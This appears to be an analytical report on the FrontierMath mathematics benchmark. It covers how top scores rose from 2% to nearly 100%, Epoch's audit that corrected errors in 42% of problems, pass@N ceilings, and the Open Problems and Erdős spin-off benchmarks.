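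Google's AI co-mathematician is the strongest example of a developer setting a record without having seen the problems. Epoch staff entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers themselves, and the developers could see neither the problems nor the system's work. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems, including three that no system Epoch had tested before had solved, while GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their system probably used more computation than earlier ones, so the result does not show that Google had the better model.

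The pattern continued after Epoch corrected the benchmark. In June 2026, Digital Applied (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Tier 4 with about 88% and was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on Tiers 1–3. In August, Qwen3.8-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 46% on Tier 4 in a test by Epoch AI.

These results rule out OpenAI's access as the main cause of the rise in FrontierMath scores, but they are much weaker evidence about OpenAI's rank at a particular moment. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports scores on the original Tiers 1–3 of 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro, 43.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 36.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's 8.6-point lead over Anthropic is about as large as the boost GPT-5.4 Pro would have received if access explained its entire held-out gap. OpenAI may well have had the better model, but the held-out results are too imprecise to confirm it.

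Neither kind of comparison can show whether OpenAI privately used FrontierMath to measure progress while developing a model. A model developed this way would probably also do better on held-out problems, because they require the same skills. Its higher score would reflect a real improvement, at least on problems of this kind.

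## How scores rose from 2% to nearly 100%, and the errors found on the way

The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to nearly 100% in 22 months. For most of that time the benchmark contained many faulty problems, and Epoch's corrections in June 2026 account for a large part of the last jump. The table omits the disputed scores that OpenAI announced for o3 and o3-mini.

| Date | System | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Version | Tester |
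|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | 2% | – | v1 (early) | Epoch |
| April 2025 | o3 | 10% | – | v1 | Epoch |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 29% | – | v1 | Epoch |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | v1 | Epoch |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | v1 | Epoch |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% | v1 | Epoch |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | v1 | Epoch |
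| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 52% | – | v1 | OpenAI |
| Spring 2026 | AI co-mathematician | – | 48% | v1 | Epoch |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | v2 | Epoch |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% | v2 | OpenAI |

Repeated testing also increased the number of Tier 4 problems that at least one system had solved, from 9 of 48 in October 2025 to 17 in January 2026 and 20 in March. Zheng and colleagues report that the AI co-mathematician solved 23 problems, including all but two of those that other systems had solved, which brings the total to 25.

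OpenAI calls Tier 4 saturated, meaning that top models now score too high to be distinguished by it. Some models' scores still differ. The same announcement gives 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. But a model better than GPT-6 Astra could solve only one more problem.

### How much was within reach in October 2025

A single score does not show whether a model could solve the other problems with more tries. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) investigated this by running GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. It measured pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts. If a model has a chance $p_i$ of solving problem $i$ on each attempt, then over $M$ problems one expects

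$$\text{pass@}N=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^N\bigr].$$

As N grows, pass@N approaches the share of problems for which $p_i$ is above zero. FrontierMath did not follow the pattern suggested by some earlier evidence from other tests, in which pass@N grows in proportion to the logarithm of N, so that every doubling of the attempts adds the same amount. If it had, enough attempts would have solved nearly every problem.

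| Attempts | Problems solved at least once | pass@N | Gain from doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 |

The gain shrank by about one point with each doubling, so Epoch guessed that GPT-5 would never get past 50%. As a check, it drew ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, all of which failed. GPT-5 may still have been able to solve some of them, because if a problem takes ten steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, it needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of one success.

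Epoch then added 95 runs of other models and set-ups. All the runs together had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Different companies' models mostly solved the same problems, and GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one that nothing else had. ChatGPT Agent was the exception, solving 14 problems that nothing else had. It was also the only system in the pool that could search the web, which helps when a problem depends on an obscure result.

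Epoch estimated the ceiling of 70% by adding 7 points to the 57% for problems that GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might solve in further runs, and about 6 points for all the other models. It admitted that the second figure was a guess. Epoch also assumed that 10% of the problems were faulty, and concluded that about 20% were sound but too hard for the models of the time.

### From 1 error in 20 to 42%

The 10% figure was meant to be cautious. Epoch's second reviews before the launch had found errors in about 5% of problems, the October study gave the original estimate as 7%, and Epoch knew at the time of uncorrected errors in only 2%.

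*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a warning sign from early 2025. The first public sample problem made no sense as stated, because one of its definitions contained the wrong formula. Finding the mistake took five minutes, but the problem had been online for four months and apparently nobody had reported it.

More errors turned up in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's changelog. Epoch fixed a faulty grading program for one Tier 4 problem and gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 for answers it had marked wrong. It also corrected the statement of a second Tier 4 problem and gave the new version to every model that had scored above 10%. Two of them solved it. Epoch found a mistake in another public problem too, where several models had correctly answered the question as printed but received no credit.

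On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. It released v2 of the benchmark on 12 June, after a human review.

| Problem set | Problems in v1 | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
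| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" but does not break them down by kind. The October study had listed three kinds: a fatally ambiguous problem statement, a wrong answer in the key, and a fault in the program that checks answers. Any of these can make a model lose the point. Epoch removed 14% of Tier 4 but less than 2% of the base set, perhaps because research-level problems are harder to repair.

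The original reviewers probably missed so many errors because checking an answer properly can mean redoing hours of specialised work. By 2026, a model could do that work for every problem. But using AI in the review may have introduced a bias. If the review covered mainly problems where models' answers differed from the answer key, it would find the errors that lowered models' scores and miss those where a model had made the same mistake as the author. Such matches should be rare when the answer is a long integer, so the effect on scores is probably small.

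Although OpenAI seems to have paid for the audit, Epoch found that the rankings of the models had changed little.

### How much the corrections raised scores

Scoring the same model on both versions of FrontierMath is the clearest way to separate the effect of corrections from progress in the models. Epoch did this for a selection of older models, and all of them scored higher on the corrected version, according to its posts reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

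GPT-5.5 Pro's scores give a rough idea of how much the corrections raised results. OpenAI reported that the model scored 52.4% on Tiers 1–3 of v1. In June, Digital Applied reported that it was level with Claude Fable 5 on v2, and Epoch's figure for Fable 5 is 87%. This suggests that the corrections added about 35 points to the score of an unchanged model, though the v2 figure is indirect and the two tests may have used different settings.

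A separate calculation gives a similar answer. Of the 290 private problems in v1, between 162 and 172 were sound (the range depends on how many of the ten public problems needed correcting). GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4%, which is 152 problems. If models could solve only sound problems, GPT-5.5 Pro had solved 88% to 94% of them before Epoch made any corrections.

Most of the difference between GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% in March and Fable 5's 87% in June probably comes from the corrections. They don't explain the earlier rise from 2% to 50%, because the errors were there throughout and held scores down. Models have also improved since June. On the same 41 Tier 4 problems, Fable 5 solved 36 and GPT-6 Astra solved 40.

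The corrections also change what the 70% ceiling means. In October 2025, no model had solved 125 of the private problems, and Epoch expected 87 of those to stay unsolved however often it reran the same models. Between 118 and 128 private problems now appear to have been faulty, so faulty problems could account for the entire 30% that seemed out of reach, rather than the 10% Epoch allowed for. This is an inference, because some faulty problems were probably solvable. For instance, a model can guess what an ambiguous question means.

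Errors would also help explain why GPT-5's gains shrank so quickly. If the answer key is wrong, $p_i$ is nearly zero for any model that does the mathematics correctly, so more attempts don't help. Even if models had solved a third of the faulty problems, the rest would make up about two thirds of the 125 unsolved ones, and six or seven of the ten problems that GPT-5 attempted another 100 times would have been faulty.

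### Early forecasts

Epoch had projected that a model would reach 70% on FrontierMath in the first half of 2026. The highest reported score on v1 was 52.4%, and 70% may have been impossible on that version. On v2, Fable 5 scored well above 70% less than three weeks before the period ended.

Other forecasts underestimated the models by much more. Tier 4 contributor He recalls a feeling when the benchmark launched that it would be safe for years and that scores would not exceed 5%. About five months later, o3 scored 10% in Epoch's own test. Epoch suggested that some Tier 4 problems might remain "unsolved by AI for decades". The first version of Tier 4 dates from July 2025, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had failed only one of the 41 private problems that remained after the audit.

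Elliot Glazer made the opposite mistake. After OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25%, he expected it to "crush the IMO" and win a gold medal. But o3-mini soon had trouble with school competition problems, which suggested otherwise. It is hard to predict how well a model will do on one kind of mathematics from its score on another, and this also applies to the FrontierMath scores near 100%.

### What a correct answer shows

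A model can get full marks on FrontierMath without proving anything. When GPT-5.2 Pro set its record in January 2026, Epoch AI asked several authors to review the solutions to their problems. Combinatorialist Jay Pantone found that the solutions to his two problems were valid but used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Ken Ono was generally favourable but thought the written explanation lacked some rigour. Another author suspected that models were failing his problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. He had needed to attempt the proof in his own research, which gave him a chance to discover that the truth was subtler.

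The best evidence of real understanding came from the topologist Joel Hass. After the model solved his problem, he proposed a harder version, and the model solved that too.

Problems also differ in how easy they are to guess. One contributor, commenting on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, treated resistance to guessing as a critical requirement. The same commenter noted that another contributor, the mathematician Daniel Litt, had written that he had not fully absorbed this requirement. Two problems in the same tier may therefore provide quite different evidence.

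GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. According to Epoch AI, the problem's author did not know about the preprint. Finding and applying a forgotten result is a useful research skill, but not the one the author meant to test. Epoch AI's paper on the Erdős benchmark cites Terence Tao's suggestion that such cases lie on a spectrum, which runs from reproducing a solution in the training data towards recombining known results in a way that can count as legitimate research.

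The problem in *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026) was unsolved only in the sense that no AI had solved it before. Its author already had the answer, as with every problem in Tiers 1–4. Yang-Hui He concludes from the Tier 4 scores that AI can solve a generic, well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. The results on problems without known answers do not support his conclusion.

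### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch and its referees grade the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems by how much a solution would matter. He gives the position in autumn 2026:

| Level | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 |

AI alone solved five of the ten problems, or about 10% of the whole set. People working with AI solved the other five, including both of those in the top two levels. The 10% figure is not comparable to a benchmark score, because it counts solutions by any system after any number of attempts. The format also favours certain kinds of mathematics, since every problem needs a verifier.

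Epoch AI has had difficulty deciding whether to credit humans or AI with a solution. In August 2026 a team used AI to settle a long-standing question about the Mathieu group $M_{23}$ by constructing a polynomial whose roots have exactly the symmetries of that group. Epoch AI first listed the problem as solved by humans, because one of the team had said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. In September it introduced the label "human + AI". It had also provisionally credited AI with a solution by a team of three people and Claude, who produced a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places.

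Epoch has also changed the list of problems after seeing solutions. The first problem AI solved was a conjecture about hypergraphs by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had failed to prove it in 2019 and in several attempts since. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian expected the solution to be publishable in a specialist journal. In July, Epoch removed the problem because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. In March it had removed another problem with an AI-generated solution for a similar reason. Both decisions may be right, but they lower the number of problems counted as solved by AI, and a problem can look less important once AI has solved it.

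Epoch AI believes that even the most impressive AI results in mathematics as of July 2026 applied known techniques. It hopes to use the benchmark to detect when a model develops new theory to solve a problem.

### FrontierMath Erdős

The Erdős benchmark is stricter because each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write its proof in Lean. In the first round, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. It disproved one with a counterexample in 15 hours for $218 and proved the other in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

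Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts with larger budgets, which raised the number of conjectures it had solved at least once from two to five. It solved one of the original two in all six attempts and the other in all four. It solved the three additional conjectures in only some of its attempts, and all 172 attempts on the remaining conjectures failed. A wrong answer key cannot explain these failures, because the conjectures have no answer key.

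The same model scored 98% on Tier 4, but the gap overstates how much harder these conjectures are to solve, because writing a proof in Lean can itself be an enormous job. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its written argument took 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the argument used. A model could therefore find a proof and still run out of money before finishing the Lean version. However, Lean does not explain the whole gap, since AI alone has also solved only a small share of Open Problems, which does not require Lean.

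People and companies with no spending limit have done much better. Epoch AI counted solutions from any source to 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026. Many came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Future models may learn these solutions in training, so Epoch proposes to compare models only on conjectures that were still open when their training data ended.
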